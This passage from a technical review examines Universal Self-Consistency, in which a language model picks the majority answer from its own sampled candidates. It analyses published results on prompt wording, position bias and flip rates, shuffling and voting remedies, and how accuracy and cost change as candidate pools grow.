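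The prompts differed too. Oh and Lee write that they used the original USC prompt without modification, but the prompt in their appendix asks for the "most consistent and plausible" path and leaves out the question. It also asks for an explanation before the choice, while the original requires the choice at the start. The word "plausible" encourages the selector to judge quality, which could make it less likely to choose the majority answer. Quality is harder to judge without the question, but the selector shouldn't need the question to count matching answers.

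Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with a prompt much closer to the original, which allows a partial check. Their single-answer baseline is the first response with an extractable answer.

| Benchmark | Share kept, prompt close to the original | Share kept, Oh and Lee's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71% | 33% |
| MATH | 59% | 41% |

These shares are again calculated from published accuracies. The same model did better with the closer prompt, but it kept much less of the gain than PaLM 2-L did. Kang and colleagues also used 8 candidates instead of 10 and a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0.9. When USC chose a response without an extractable answer, they substituted the first valid response, which helped USC. The prompt may explain part of the difference, but isolating its effect would require running both prompts on the same pools of candidates.

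Llama-3.1-8B kept much less, 18% by the same calculation, on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict what a given Python function will output. The answers are short and a program can compare them exactly, so free-form answers can't be the whole problem.

The effect of length is harder to assess because Oh and Lee's "short-answer" and "long-answer" labels don't describe how much text the selector has to read. A GSM8K candidate contains a full worked solution before its short final answer. On TruthfulQA, a long-answer task, the prompt limits each response to one or two sentences. Llama-3.1-8B closed more of the gap to perfect detection on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K (28% against 15%), as did Llama-3.3-70B (40% against 24%), but Qwen3-8B closed slightly less (11% against 15%). The tasks differ in too many other ways to attribute these differences to length. A cleaner test would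 be to shorten the same candidates to their final answers and check whether the selector finds the majority more often.

### Whether selectors count

To follow the majority reliably, a selector has to find each candidate's conclusion, decide which conclusions match, count the responses in each group and choose one from the largest. If it chooses wrongly, the index it returns doesn't show which step failed. A selector could also reach the majority answer without counting, by solving the problem itself and choosing a response that agrees with its own solution. On questions where the majority is usually right, this would lead to much the same choices as counting.

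The selector's written replies give a little evidence about how it chooses. In Kang and colleagues' two examples, the selector compared answers on the word problem about Elise but not on the programming problem. The programming task was to add 1 to one digit in a list so that the product of the digits is as large as possible, and the chosen program adds 1 to the smallest digit. Another program might try every digit and keep the largest product. To count votes, the selector would have to work out that these two programs always return the same result. The lack of a written comparison is a reason to suspect that it didn't do this, but doesn't show that it didn't.

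A model that doesn't count the answers may instead choose a candidate by its position in the list. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* reports that the distribution of GPT-4o-mini's choices suggests position bias, which would bring its majority score closer to that of a random pick.

If counting is the weak step, USC should find the majority answer less reliably as the number of candidates grows. Chen and colleagues' results fit this, since the match rate fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16. Oh and Lee's results on TruthfulQA don't fit. USC's choice came from the majority set 81.4% of the time with 5 candidates, 79.2% with 10 and 83.4% with 20. The short responses may have helped there. The mix of answers may also have changed with the number of candidates, and these figures can't isolate USC's ability to select the majority answer without a random-choice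 baseline for each number of candidates.

One task in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) makes the count explicit by asking whether more of the final answers to a set of mathematics problems are even or odd, with −1 for a tie. With only two labels, the model doesn't have to decide how similar two answers are, although it still has to solve every problem. A similar test for USC could use existing candidates in known proportions, such as five that answer 30 and three that answer 32. Making the larger group wrong on half of the questions would distinguish a selector that counts from one that judges correctness, since only the first would keep choosing the majority.

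### Reasoning models

A model with a reasoning mode could list the candidates' answers and tally them before it replies. That might remove many of the errors seen in older models, but the studies above give little direct evidence. Qwen3-8B has a reasoning mode, but Oh and Lee limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for long reasoning. Kang and colleagues tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medium-difficulty MATH problems. Voting over 16 responses raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 86.5%, and a selector that always chose the majority answer would have matched that gain, but their comparison for this model doesn't include USC.

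Ma and Zhang's main comparison also concerns a different procedure. They used eight new responses to overturn the original vote if enough of them agreed on another answer. New responses from the same reasoning model rarely changed the result, and never did when the rule required at least seven to agree. The majority answer in one pool therefore usually survives a second round of sampling, which makes it a fairly stable target for a selector. The comparison doesn't show whether a reasoning model would find that answer by reading the original 16 responses, which is harder in one respect because the model would have to compare all of them in a single prompt.

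## Whether the order of candidates changes the choice

Reordering the candidates doesn't change the result of a vote count unless there is a tie, but it does change the prompt a selector reads. Earlier research had found that language models grading answers can favor certain positions, so Chen and colleagues tested whether order affected USC.

### The original shuffle test

Chen and colleagues put the candidates into five random orders, had PaLM 2-L choose from each, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The table compares these results with the scores from their main experiment. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

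| Benchmark | Measure | Main experiment | Mean of five shuffles | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Accuracy | 90.2 | 89.7 | 0.3 |
| MATH | Accuracy | 37.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 67.7 | 68.3 | 0.6 |
| GovReport | ROUGE-1 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 0.1 |
| SummScreen | ROUGE-1 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 0.3 |

"Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation" concludes that the order of candidates has minimal effect. This is right for benchmark averages, but an average can't show a person who asks one question whether a different order would have produced a different answer.

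Suppose a selector gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the candidates are shuffled, it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. The score is still 80, although 20 results have changed. The score also stays the same if the selector switches from one correct candidate to another, or from one wrong candidate to another.

The standard deviation gives a rough idea of how many results changed. Suppose the order decides the result on m questions, each of these is right with probability 1/2, and the results are independent, like coin flips. The number of right answers then varies between shuffles with a standard deviation of

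$$\sqrt{m \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{2}$$

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 questions, so if Chen and colleagues used all of it, a standard deviation of 0.3 points is about four questions. If reordering the candidates made the answers to m questions independently right or wrong with equal probability, the standard deviation would be √m/2 questions. Solving for m gives 63, or 5% of the test set. The same calculation for TruthfulQA, with 817 questions and a standard deviation of 0.6 points, gives 96 questions, or 12%.

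These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the affected questions came out right 90% of the time instead of 50%, producing the same spread would take 174 GSM8K questions. If a shuffle tended to help or hurt many questions together, fewer would be enough. Randomness in the selector's replies would also add to the spread, even if order had no effect. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval around 0.3 runs from about 0.18 to 0.86, which corresponds to 22 to about 520 questions at the 50% rate.

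On GSM8K, the shuffled runs averaged 89.7%. A selector that always took the first candidate would score about the same as the random pick, 82.9%, so the mean rules it out. A stable score across shuffles would not be enough to do so, because such a selector's score would also vary little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.0 points, as chance differences mostly cancel over 1,319 questions.

Position bias can therefore lower USC's average score towards that of a random pick, but not below it. This no longer holds if the program sorts the candidates, for example by listing one model's answers before another's.

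### Which positions the selector chose

*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* includes a more revealing test. The paper proposes a selection method called ReFeri and compares it with USC and other methods. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote five candidates per question at temperature 1.0, with worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B then chose from each set. This departs from USC proper for the two GPT sets, because the selector had not written the candidates.

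The order tests use the set labelled GPT-4o-mini. Given the study's settings, this label appears to refer to the model that wrote the candidates, so Llama-3.1-8B probably made the choices below. The last column gives the accuracy in the default order, then in two random orders.

| Benchmark | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | No valid choice | Accuracy in three orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
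| MATH500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 0% | 77.8, 78.0, 77.2 |
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 77.0% | 13.4% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 0% | 35.0, 35.6, 35.2 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 73.8% | 21.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0% | 76.8, 76.6, 76.6 |
| MuSR, object placement | 51.6% | 18.0% | 11.7% | 7.4% | 11.3% | 0% | 60.9, 59.8, 56.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 34.2% | 19.1% | 7.2% | 24.0% | 15.5% | 0% | 63.7, 63.2, 63.6 |
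| MuSR, team allocation | 34.0% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 42.8% | 74.4, 75.6, 77.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.7% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 26.3% | 0% | 46.0, 41.9, 45.0 |

On MATH500, the selector took the first candidate 90.2% of the time. This may have done little harm, because when all five candidates agree, any choice is correct under the instruction. A program that counted votes perfectly and returned the earliest member of the majority set would also return the first candidate on most questions. Showing that position overrode agreement would require data on how often the selector took the first candidate when it was outside the majority set.

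On GPQA, by contrast, the selector spread its choices fairly evenly over the five positions, yet accuracy fell from 46.0% to 41.9% in one of the new orders. The test used 198 GPQA questions, so the number of right answers fell from 91 to 83. At least eight results changed, and more if some questions went from wrong to right, so an even spread doesn't mean that the choices are stable. On the 256 object-placement puzzles, the gap between the best and worst orders was 11 questions.

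The test used only three orders and ran each once, so it can't separate the effect of order from other variation in the selector's replies. The average over all seven benchmarks barely changed (62.1, 61.5 and 61.6), much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Scores on GPQA and MuSR changed more because their test sets are small, so a few questions have a larger effect. The questions may also be harder, with candidates disagreeing more often.

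A separate problem on team allocation is that the selector gave no valid choice on 42.8% of the puzzles. Accuracy was 74.4%, higher than the 57.2% of puzzles with a valid choice, so the program must still have returned a candidate after many of the failures. A large part of that score therefore comes from the fallback rather than the selector. Adding the worked examples to the selection prompt eliminated the failures.

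The prompt also affected which positions the selector chose most often. On MMLU-Pro, adding worked examples cut the first candidate's share from 34.2% to 18.8% and raised the second's from 19.1% to 31.0%. Prompting the model to act as a judge shifted its choices toward the end of the list, and it chose the fifth candidate 48.3% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 42.4% on GPQA. Position bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a developer who rewrites the prompt needs to measure it again.

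### The same SQL queries in two orders

The most direct test is to give a selector the same candidates in two orders and check whether it makes the same choice. Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this for SQL database queries in *Replacing Training with Memory*. Their selector, Qwen3-Coder-30B, received the question, a description of the database and eight queries with their execution results, and ranked the queries by correctness. This is only loosely prompted self-selection, because the criterion was correctness rather than consistency and other models had written the queries.

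The selector put the same query first under both orders in 19.0% of cases, compared with a measured 12.6% for random choice. Reordering the list therefore appears to have changed the choice about four times out of five.

Most of those changes may have been harmless. Jeong and colleagues note that the eight candidates formed only about two groups by execution result, so many of the queries were interchangeable. Suppose that five queries return one result and three return another, and that the selector always picks at random from the five. It will choose the same query twice only 20% of the time, even though the user gets the same result every time. The measured 19.0% is consistent with a selector whose choices almost always return the same result, and also with one that often switches between results. Counting how often the chosen queries return the same result would show which is the case.

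Choosing the same query under both orders was no sign that it was correct either. Based on the published rates, about 60% of these repeated choices were correct, compared with 69% for random choices that happened to coincide.

Tests on free-form answers need to measure both how often reordering the candidates changes which one the selector chooses and how often it changes the answer. Only a change in the answer affects a user who wants a fact or a number, but either change can matter for a summary or an explanation.

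### Flip rate and positional tilt

The flip rate is the share of questions on which reordering the candidates changes the choice. Positional tilt is how unevenly those changing choices fall across the positions. A selector whose choices change often but fall evenly across the positions has a high flip rate and no tilt.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show exactly how the two combine. They worked with multiple-choice questions, but the argument applies to any list of K candidates. Show the list in K rotations (ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA for four candidates), so that each candidate appears once in each position. If the selector always chooses the same candidate, its choices fall once on every position. Only the questions that flip can make the totals uneven. If F is the flip rate and $g_r$ is the share of choices at position r among the flipping questions, the share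 of all choices at position r is

$$f_r = (1-F)\,\frac{1}{K} + F\,g_r$$

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives $f_r - 1/K = F(g_r - 1/K)$. The standard deviation of the overall shares is therefore the flip rate times the standard deviation of $g_r$, which Ok and colleagues call positional skew and which is the measure of tilt used here.

A made-up example shows why the overall shares are not enough. Two selectors each answer 100 questions in four rotations, for 400 choices.

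| | Selector X | Selector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that flip | 60 | 20 |
| First-position choices on flipping questions | 84 of 240 (35%) | 44 of 80 (55%) |
| First-position choices on stable questions | 40 of 160 (25%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |
| First-position choices overall | 124 of 400 (31%) | 124 of 400 (31%) |

Selectors X and Y both choose the first position 31% of the time, but changing the order of candidates changes X's choice on three times as many questions as Y's. A bar chart of chosen positions, the usual evidence for position bias, would not show this difference.

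Ok and colleagues measured both quantities in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models flipped less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. For a given model and benchmark, flips occurred mostly where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Tilt followed the model's general preference for certain option letters. If selectors behave in the same way, flips should occur mainly when the pool is divided, and an incorrect switch there would lower accuracy only slightly because neither answer has much more support. This is still a prediction, because multiple-choice options are short and fixed, while USC candidates can be several paragraphs long.

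### Position effects in recent models

Recent results suggest that stronger models favor particular positions less, but still change their choices when the order changes. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested models that read images as well as text. For each of 300 prompts, a judge saw three or four generated images in three rotated orders and picked the best one each time. Seo then compared the chosen image with human ratings that the judge hadn't seen.

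The smaller judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, picked the first image in 48.8% of its calls, compared with 27.8% for an even spread across positions. Its choice changed between orders on 59.7% of prompts. The 8-billion-parameter version picked the first image 27.3% of the time, almost exactly the even rate, but its choice still changed on 43.0% of prompts. A random chooser would have changed on about 92%. Checking only how often the larger judge picked each position would therefore have missed the effect of order on its choices.

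Seo also checked whether the smaller judge's tilt came from the format of the request. The judge chose the first image 51.8% of the time when meaningless codes replaced the letter labels, and 44.8% of the time when it was asked for a single choice instead of a full ranking. It seems to have favored whatever came first, not the letter A. Because the test used images and asked for the best one, the percentages shouldn't be carried over to USC, but the distinction between tilt and flips probably can be.

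In a broader study, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models from Qwen3-1.7B up to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They placed the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the gap between the best and worst accuracy. When the models answered directly, with no worked examples, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

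Asking the models to think step by step reduced the gap for six of the eight, to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The gap stayed at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy barely varied with position when its thinking mode was on. Letting a USC selector compare the candidates before it names an index may therefore also make its choice depend less on their order.

Results in English may not hold in other languages. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese and 3.6 in English, while DeepSeek-V4's was 2.2 in Chinese and 1.5 in English.

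Li and colleagues also tested longer inputs, in which one of 20 documents contained the answer. Most models did worse when that document was in the middle, but in English the gap was only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B. This layout is closer to a USC prompt than a multiple-choice question is, but the task is easier than USC in one respect, because the model needs only one document, while a selector looking for a majority has to use every candidate.

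All these gaps are differences in average accuracy, so they have the same limitation as the original shuffle test. A model can be equally accurate whether the correct answer is at A or D, yet get different questions right in each case. Li and colleagues' findings are therefore good evidence that bias toward particular positions shrinks with model size and reasoning, but weaker evidence about how often reordering changes a model's choice.

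None of these studies settles whether a model is less sensitive to order when it chooses among its own answers, as in USC itself. The closest evidence is in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which reanalyzes older data in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of a product, paper or film. Each pair appeared in both orders. Across 27 sets of comparisons, position determined the choice for 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times out of ten in one set, while Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time in another.

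On average, position decided 42% of the items when the model-written text was the selector's own and 41% when another model had written it. But these averages cover only four comparisons and hide large differences in opposite directions. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of items by position with its own product descriptions and 26% with those of other models, while the figures for Mixtral 8x22B were 26% and 58%. Authorship doesn't reliably prevent position effects, and these figures are too few and too variable to show whether it affects them at all.

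### Random order and repeated selection

Shuffling the candidates before the selection call is the remedy that adds the least computation, since it requires no extra model calls. When a program lists candidates from different sources in a fixed order, shuffling keeps the model's preference for certain positions from consistently favoring one source. It doesn't reduce how often reordering changes the choice (the flip rate), because the user still gets the choice from a single order. Shuffling has no effect in plain USC, where independent samples already arrive in random order.

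To reduce flips, a program has to run the selection more than once and combine the results. With eight candidates and five orders, the procedure is:

1. Sample the eight candidates once.
2. Make five selection prompts, each with the candidates in a different random order.
3. Translate each chosen number back to the original candidate.
4. Return the candidate with the most choices.

This takes 13 calls instead of nine. Each selection call includes all eight candidates, so selection uses five times as many input tokens, but the calls can run at the same time.

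Voting over several orders reduces errors that vary with the order but reinforces those that don't, so the gain depends on how often a single call is right. Suppose the pool contains two answers and the selector chooses the majority answer 70% of the time, independently in each order. A vote over three orders chooses it 78% of the time, and a vote over five chooses it 84% of the time. If the selector chooses the majority answer only 40% of the time, a vote over three orders lowers this to 35%.

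In Seo's experiment, voting over three orders of the candidates raised the smaller judge's gain over a random pick from 0.039 to 0.065, on a rating scale from 0 to 1, but increased the time per decision from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds. The oracle's gain was 0.199.

Voting over the selections brings back the problem that USC was meant to solve, which is recognizing when free-form answers agree. Suppose candidates 0, 1 and 2 all answer 30, candidate 3 answers 32, and five different orders lead the model to choose candidates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Three of the five selections have the answer 30, but candidate 3 wins with two votes. To count votes by answer, the program would have to recognize that the first three candidates agree, and if it could do that, it could have counted the original candidates' answers directly.

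Averaging ranks can reduce this problem. The selector ranks the whole list on each run, and the program averages each candidate's rank over the runs, so a candidate gets credit for second place as well as first. The Borda count does much the same by adding up points for each rank. Bito, Ren and He (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* with Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked films according to a user's past ratings. They measured how similar two rankings were with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

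Reversing a list of ten films gave rankings with an average tau of 0.67, so about five pairs of films in six kept their relative order. With 30 films, tau fell to 0.47. Adding up the ranks from three shuffled runs made the final rankings more consistent between sets of runs, raising tau from 0.71 to 0.79 for ten films and from 0.51 to 0.68 for 30. The rankings were only slightly more accurate, if at all. Bito and colleagues' method asks for the best film, removes it from the list and repeats. This made the full rankings more stable, but it doesn't help a selector that needs only the top candidate, because the first step is an ordinary selection call.

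A program that can read token probabilities can also make two selection calls, the second with the candidates in reverse order. It multiplies the two probabilities that the selector gives each candidate and returns the candidate with the highest product. In a list of eight, the first candidate moves to eighth place and the second to seventh, so a steady preference for earlier positions cancels out. A preference for both ends over the middle does not cancel, because a candidate at one end moves to the other.

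Ok and colleagues found that this procedure reduced the number of flipping questions by about a third and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, as many questions that had flipped became consistently wrong. Dividing out the model's general preference for each letter mainly reduced tilt and left the flip rate almost unchanged, so a developer has to know whether the problem is flipping or tilt before choosing a correction.

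### Shuffling within groups

Jeong and colleagues limited the shuffling to candidates already known to agree. Their program runs all the queries, groups them by result and lists the largest group first. It then shuffles the queries within each group, keeps the order of the groups fixed, and averages each query's rank over several runs.

| Method | Same query chosen under both starting orders | Same query chosen, and correct |
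|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| One selection | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Ranks averaged over full shuffles | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| Ranks averaged over shuffles within groups | 29.0% | 19.2% |
| The same, with a tie-break | 33.2% | 22.6% |

The tie-break applies when the two leading queries are too close. To check this, the program subtracts the leader's rank from the runner-up's in each run, then divides the mean difference by its standard error. With four runs, the leader wins if this ratio reaches about 2.35, the 95% point of the relevant t-distribution. Differences of 1, 2, 1 and 0 give 2.45, so the leader wins. Differences of 1, 2, 1 and −1 give 1.19, which counts as a tie, so a separate scoring model rates each query individually. Four runs with the tie-break were about as consistent as eight without it.

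Some of the improvement comes from the design, because the program sorts the groups before every run, which makes the two starting orders much more alike when they reach the selector. Sorting also turns a bias towards the first position into a bias towards the most common result, which helps when that result is right but hurts when it is wrong.

The effect on accuracy was small. On one set of eight candidates per question, the full method answered 72.62% of 1,534 database questions correctly, compared with 72.23% for a single listwise selection, a difference of six questions. Without the tie-break, the score was also 72.23%, so the extra orders seem to have added nothing on their own. Selection calls rose from 0.71 to 2.97 per question, and the input from about 3,300 to 15,800 tokens. (The average can be below one presumably because queries that all return the same result need no selection.)

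This method also needs a reliable way to group the candidates, and summaries and explanations don't have one. A model can group them, but that takes another call, and the grouping may also depend on the order of the candidates.

### Accepting a choice only when the orders agree

A program can also run the selection with the candidates in several orders, return the choice if it is the same every time, and otherwise use a fallback, such as the greedy answer or a person's decision. Agreement across orders then serves as a crude substitute for a confidence score, which USC lacks.

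Seo's smaller judge made the same choice in all three orders on 121 of the 300 prompts. On those, its gain over a random pick was 0.141, compared with 0.039 over all prompts. On the other 179, it did worse than a random pick, with a gain of −0.030. Image quality varied more on the 121 prompts than on the rest, so the judge's consistency there wasn't simply a result of any image being good enough. Accepting a choice that matched in at least two of the three orders kept 80.7% of the prompts, with a gain of 0.094.

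For the larger judge, the same rule discarded good choices. Even on prompts where the judge's choice changed with the order, that choice beat a random pick by 0.068. The rule works when choices that change with the order tend to be bad, and a developer can find out whether they are only by checking the rejected cases as well as the accepted ones.

Checking whether two different judges agreed when shown the same order was a poor replacement for rotating the list. The 4-billion-parameter judge and a weaker one, SmolVLM2, agreed on 59 prompts, and on those prompts their choice was worse than random by 0.060. Both favored early positions, so they could agree on an image because of its place in the list rather than its content. Rotating the list removes this kind of agreement because a judge that follows position picks a different image each time.

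With text candidates, requiring the selector to choose the same candidate each time can be far too strict. Jeong and colleagues' selector repeated its exact choice only 19.0% of the time, so this rule would have rejected the other 81%, including many switches between queries with the same result. The program should compare the answers in the chosen candidates instead. Numbers are simple to compare, but prose requires another model call to check whether the selected texts reach the same conclusion. Comparing two or three selected texts is still a smaller task than finding the majority among eight.

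## How the number of candidates affects accuracy and cost

Voting works with any number of samples because the program reads one answer from each response, adds one to a tally and can then discard the text. Counting the hundredth candidate takes no more computation than counting the first. USC has no tally to update, so if a ninth candidate arrives after a selection among eight, the selector has to read all nine from the beginning.

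The candidates must all fit within the model's context length, the most text it can process at once, which limits how many can be compared. If the question and instructions take 300 tokens and each candidate takes 500, a model with a limit of 8,192 tokens can fit 15 candidates, and one with a limit of 128,000 can fit 255. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation but expect it to matter little, because the cost of sampling keeps the number of candidates small in practice.

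Counting votes usually gives more accurate results as the number of samples grows, though the gains shrink. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 68.2% of 500 MMLU questions correctly with one sample, 72.4% with a vote over 4, 75.0% with 8 and 76.4% with 16. USC can benefit similarly from extra samples only if the selector can still choose well from a longer list.

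### The original scaling test

Chen and colleagues varied the number of candidates on four benchmarks. Scores on TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL kept rising with more candidates. SummScreen scores stopped improving after 5 candidates, and GSM8K accuracy fell at 16. The researchers recommend a small number of candidates, such as 8, as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

The paper's test can't separate its two suggested causes, long prompts and imperfect counting, because going from 8 to 16 candidates doubles both the prompt's length and the number of answers to count. Comparing the benchmarks doesn't help much either, since they differ in subject and answer format as well as length.

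The SummScreen result may need neither explanation. More samples may add little once five summaries have shown what a typical one contains. The drop on GSM8K is harder to explain this way. It is consistent with the selector matching the vote less often at 16 candidates.

A researcher could test the effect of prompt length alone by adding irrelevant text to eight candidates until the prompt is as long as one with 16. They could also shorten 16 candidates until the prompt is as long as one with eight, which would test the effect of the number of candidates alone.

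### Newer tests with larger pools

Ontalvilla and colleagues ran USC on HumanEval with up to 128 candidates, using a prompt close to the original. Each score below is an average over 50 random draws from a pool of 512 responses per problem.

| Model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 69.3% | 70.0% | 69.7% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 84.8% | 84.0% | – |

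Llama's accuracy with USC peaked at 8 candidates, and by 128 it had lost more than half of its gain over a single sample. Qwen's peaked at 16, and its row ends at 64 because the researchers report USC only as far as the context length allows. The larger pools still contained useful information, since the researchers' vector-based selection method kept improving, reaching 70.1% for Llama with 128 candidates and 88.1% for Qwen with 256.

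Oh and Lee compared USC with voting. Increasing the number of responses from 5 to 20 raised voting's accuracy by 3.3 points on GSM8K and 5.5 on MATH, but raised USC's by 0.7 and 0.9. On MATH, USC was more accurate with 10 responses (30.9%) than with 20 (29.5%). On TriviaQA, however, USC gained about as much as voting, rising from 65.5% to 68.0% while voting rose from 70.9% to 73.1%.

USC also stops helping on open-ended prompts when there are enough candidates, at least with a very small model. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 120 requests for tasks such as brainstorming and creative writing, and had another model score the answers from 1 to 10. USC improved on a single sample by 0.33 points with 8 candidates and 0.21 with 16, but gave no measurable gain with 64. On 50 mathematics problems it never helped,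 and with 16 candidates it got six fewer right than a single sample.

In their main experiment, Ahmed and Elafifi cut each candidate to a fixed length so that all 64 would fit in the prompt. Giving the selector the full text didn't change the pattern. This is some evidence that the number of candidates matters more than their length, though only for a 3-billion-parameter model that selected poorly on mathematics at any pool size.

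### Choosing from up to 160 options

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) studied much longer lists, giving models a question and between 5 and 160 numbered options, exactly one of which was correct. The tasks included finding the passage relevant to a HotpotQA question, choosing a diagnosis from hospital records (the MIMIC dataset) and classifying scientific papers. Most tests used 200 questions per dataset and open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families.

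Accuracy fell on every dataset as the lists grew. In a larger run with 1,000 HotpotQA questions, increasing the number of options from 5 to 160 lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4 lost less accuracy than the open models on MIMIC, but it still fell from 98.5% with 5 options to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Asking the open models to reason step by step or criticise their own choice raised some scores, but accuracy still fell as the lists grew.

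To test length separately, Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of filler. With the most filler, accuracy on HotpotQA was the same or up to 2.5 points higher for the three models tested. On MIMIC it was 3 to 8.5 points lower, a far smaller drop than adding options caused. However, the filler was easy to ignore, because it was one short paragraph repeated many times, with a notice that it contained nothing relevant to the question. A USC selector can't ignore text as easily, because every candidate might count towards the majority.

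As the list grew, the models also chose options near the start more often, although the correct answers were spread evenly. With 160 options on MIMIC, an even spread would put 20% of choices among the first 32. Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices there, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen3-30B 46%. When the researchers moved the correct option later in the list without changing the other options, Llama chose it less often, and the effect was stronger in longer lists.

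A preference for low numbers could produce the same pattern, since early options normally have low numbers. Lin and colleagues checked this by reversing the numbering, so that the first option had the highest number. The models still favored the start of the list. Changing the labels on USC candidates is therefore unlikely to remove this kind of bias.

### How closely these lists resemble a pool of samples

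In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, each option added to a list is another wrong answer, so a random pick is right 20% of the time with 5 options and 0.6% of the time with 160. Adding candidates to a USC pool doesn't make a random pick less accurate, because they all come from the same model and question. If 70% of the model's samples give one answer, about 70% of the pool will give it at any size.

Lin and colleagues also asked the selector for the one correct option, whereas USC asks for an answer that agrees with the majority, so any member of the majority set will do. Their options were short, averaging between 9 and 116 tokens depending on the dataset, while a worked solution can take several hundred. The falls in accuracy they found therefore can't be assumed to apply to USC.

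The drift towards early positions might carry over, but it would harm accuracy less. Suppose 112 of 160 candidates agree and the selector uses only the first 32. The same answer will still have a majority among those 32 about 99% of the time, because they are a random sample of the pool. The selector's accuracy would therefore level off as the pool grew instead of falling. The falls on GSM8K and HumanEval suggest that something else also gets worse with larger pools, such as matching or counting the answers.

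### Selecting in rounds

A program can avoid long lists by splitting the candidates into groups, having the model select one from each, and repeating this with the winners until one remains. For 16 candidates in groups of four, this takes five selection calls, and each prompt contains four candidates instead of 16. The first four calls can run at the same time.

Lin and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose the best option in each small group, then choose among the winners in further rounds until one remained. On lists of 160 HotpotQA options, this raised accuracy from 57.5% for a single selection to 71.0%, and time per question from 2.46 to 6.04 seconds. It took 42 calls, which is what groups of five require (32 in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1). Groups of 10 or 20 generally did better than smaller ones. Repeating the selection over shuffled lists scored 76.5% in the same comparison, but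 averaged only 54.4% when the researchers reran it with five random seeds. They don't explain the difference.

Selecting in rounds creates a new kind of error, because a good option that loses in its group is not considered again. Lin and colleagues found that the correct option reached the final round less often as the lists of options grew.

For USC there is a further problem, which occurs even if the selector never makes a mistake. The majority in most of the groups may not be the majority in the whole pool. Suppose nine of 15 candidates answer 30 and six answer 32, and the program splits them like this:

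| Group | Answer 30 | Answer 32 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 32 |

The final round contains one candidate with the answer 30 and two with 32, so the selector returns 32. Randomly splitting such a pool produces this result 6% of the time (300 of 5,005 equally likely arrangements). Passing on the size of each winning group wouldn't help, since 32 would have six votes and 30 only five. Correcting the error would require the full count from every group, including the losing answers, and a way to match answers between groups.

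Another version moves a window down the list and carries each window's winner into the next. That winner then counts as only one candidate, even if it agreed with many others in earlier windows, so the last few candidates have too much influence on the result.

### The cost of 8 and 16 candidates

Suppose each candidate is 500 tokens long and the selector replies with one line. Leaving out the question and instructions, the token counts are:

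| | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Written while sampling | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Read during selection | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Written during selection | about 10 | about 10 |

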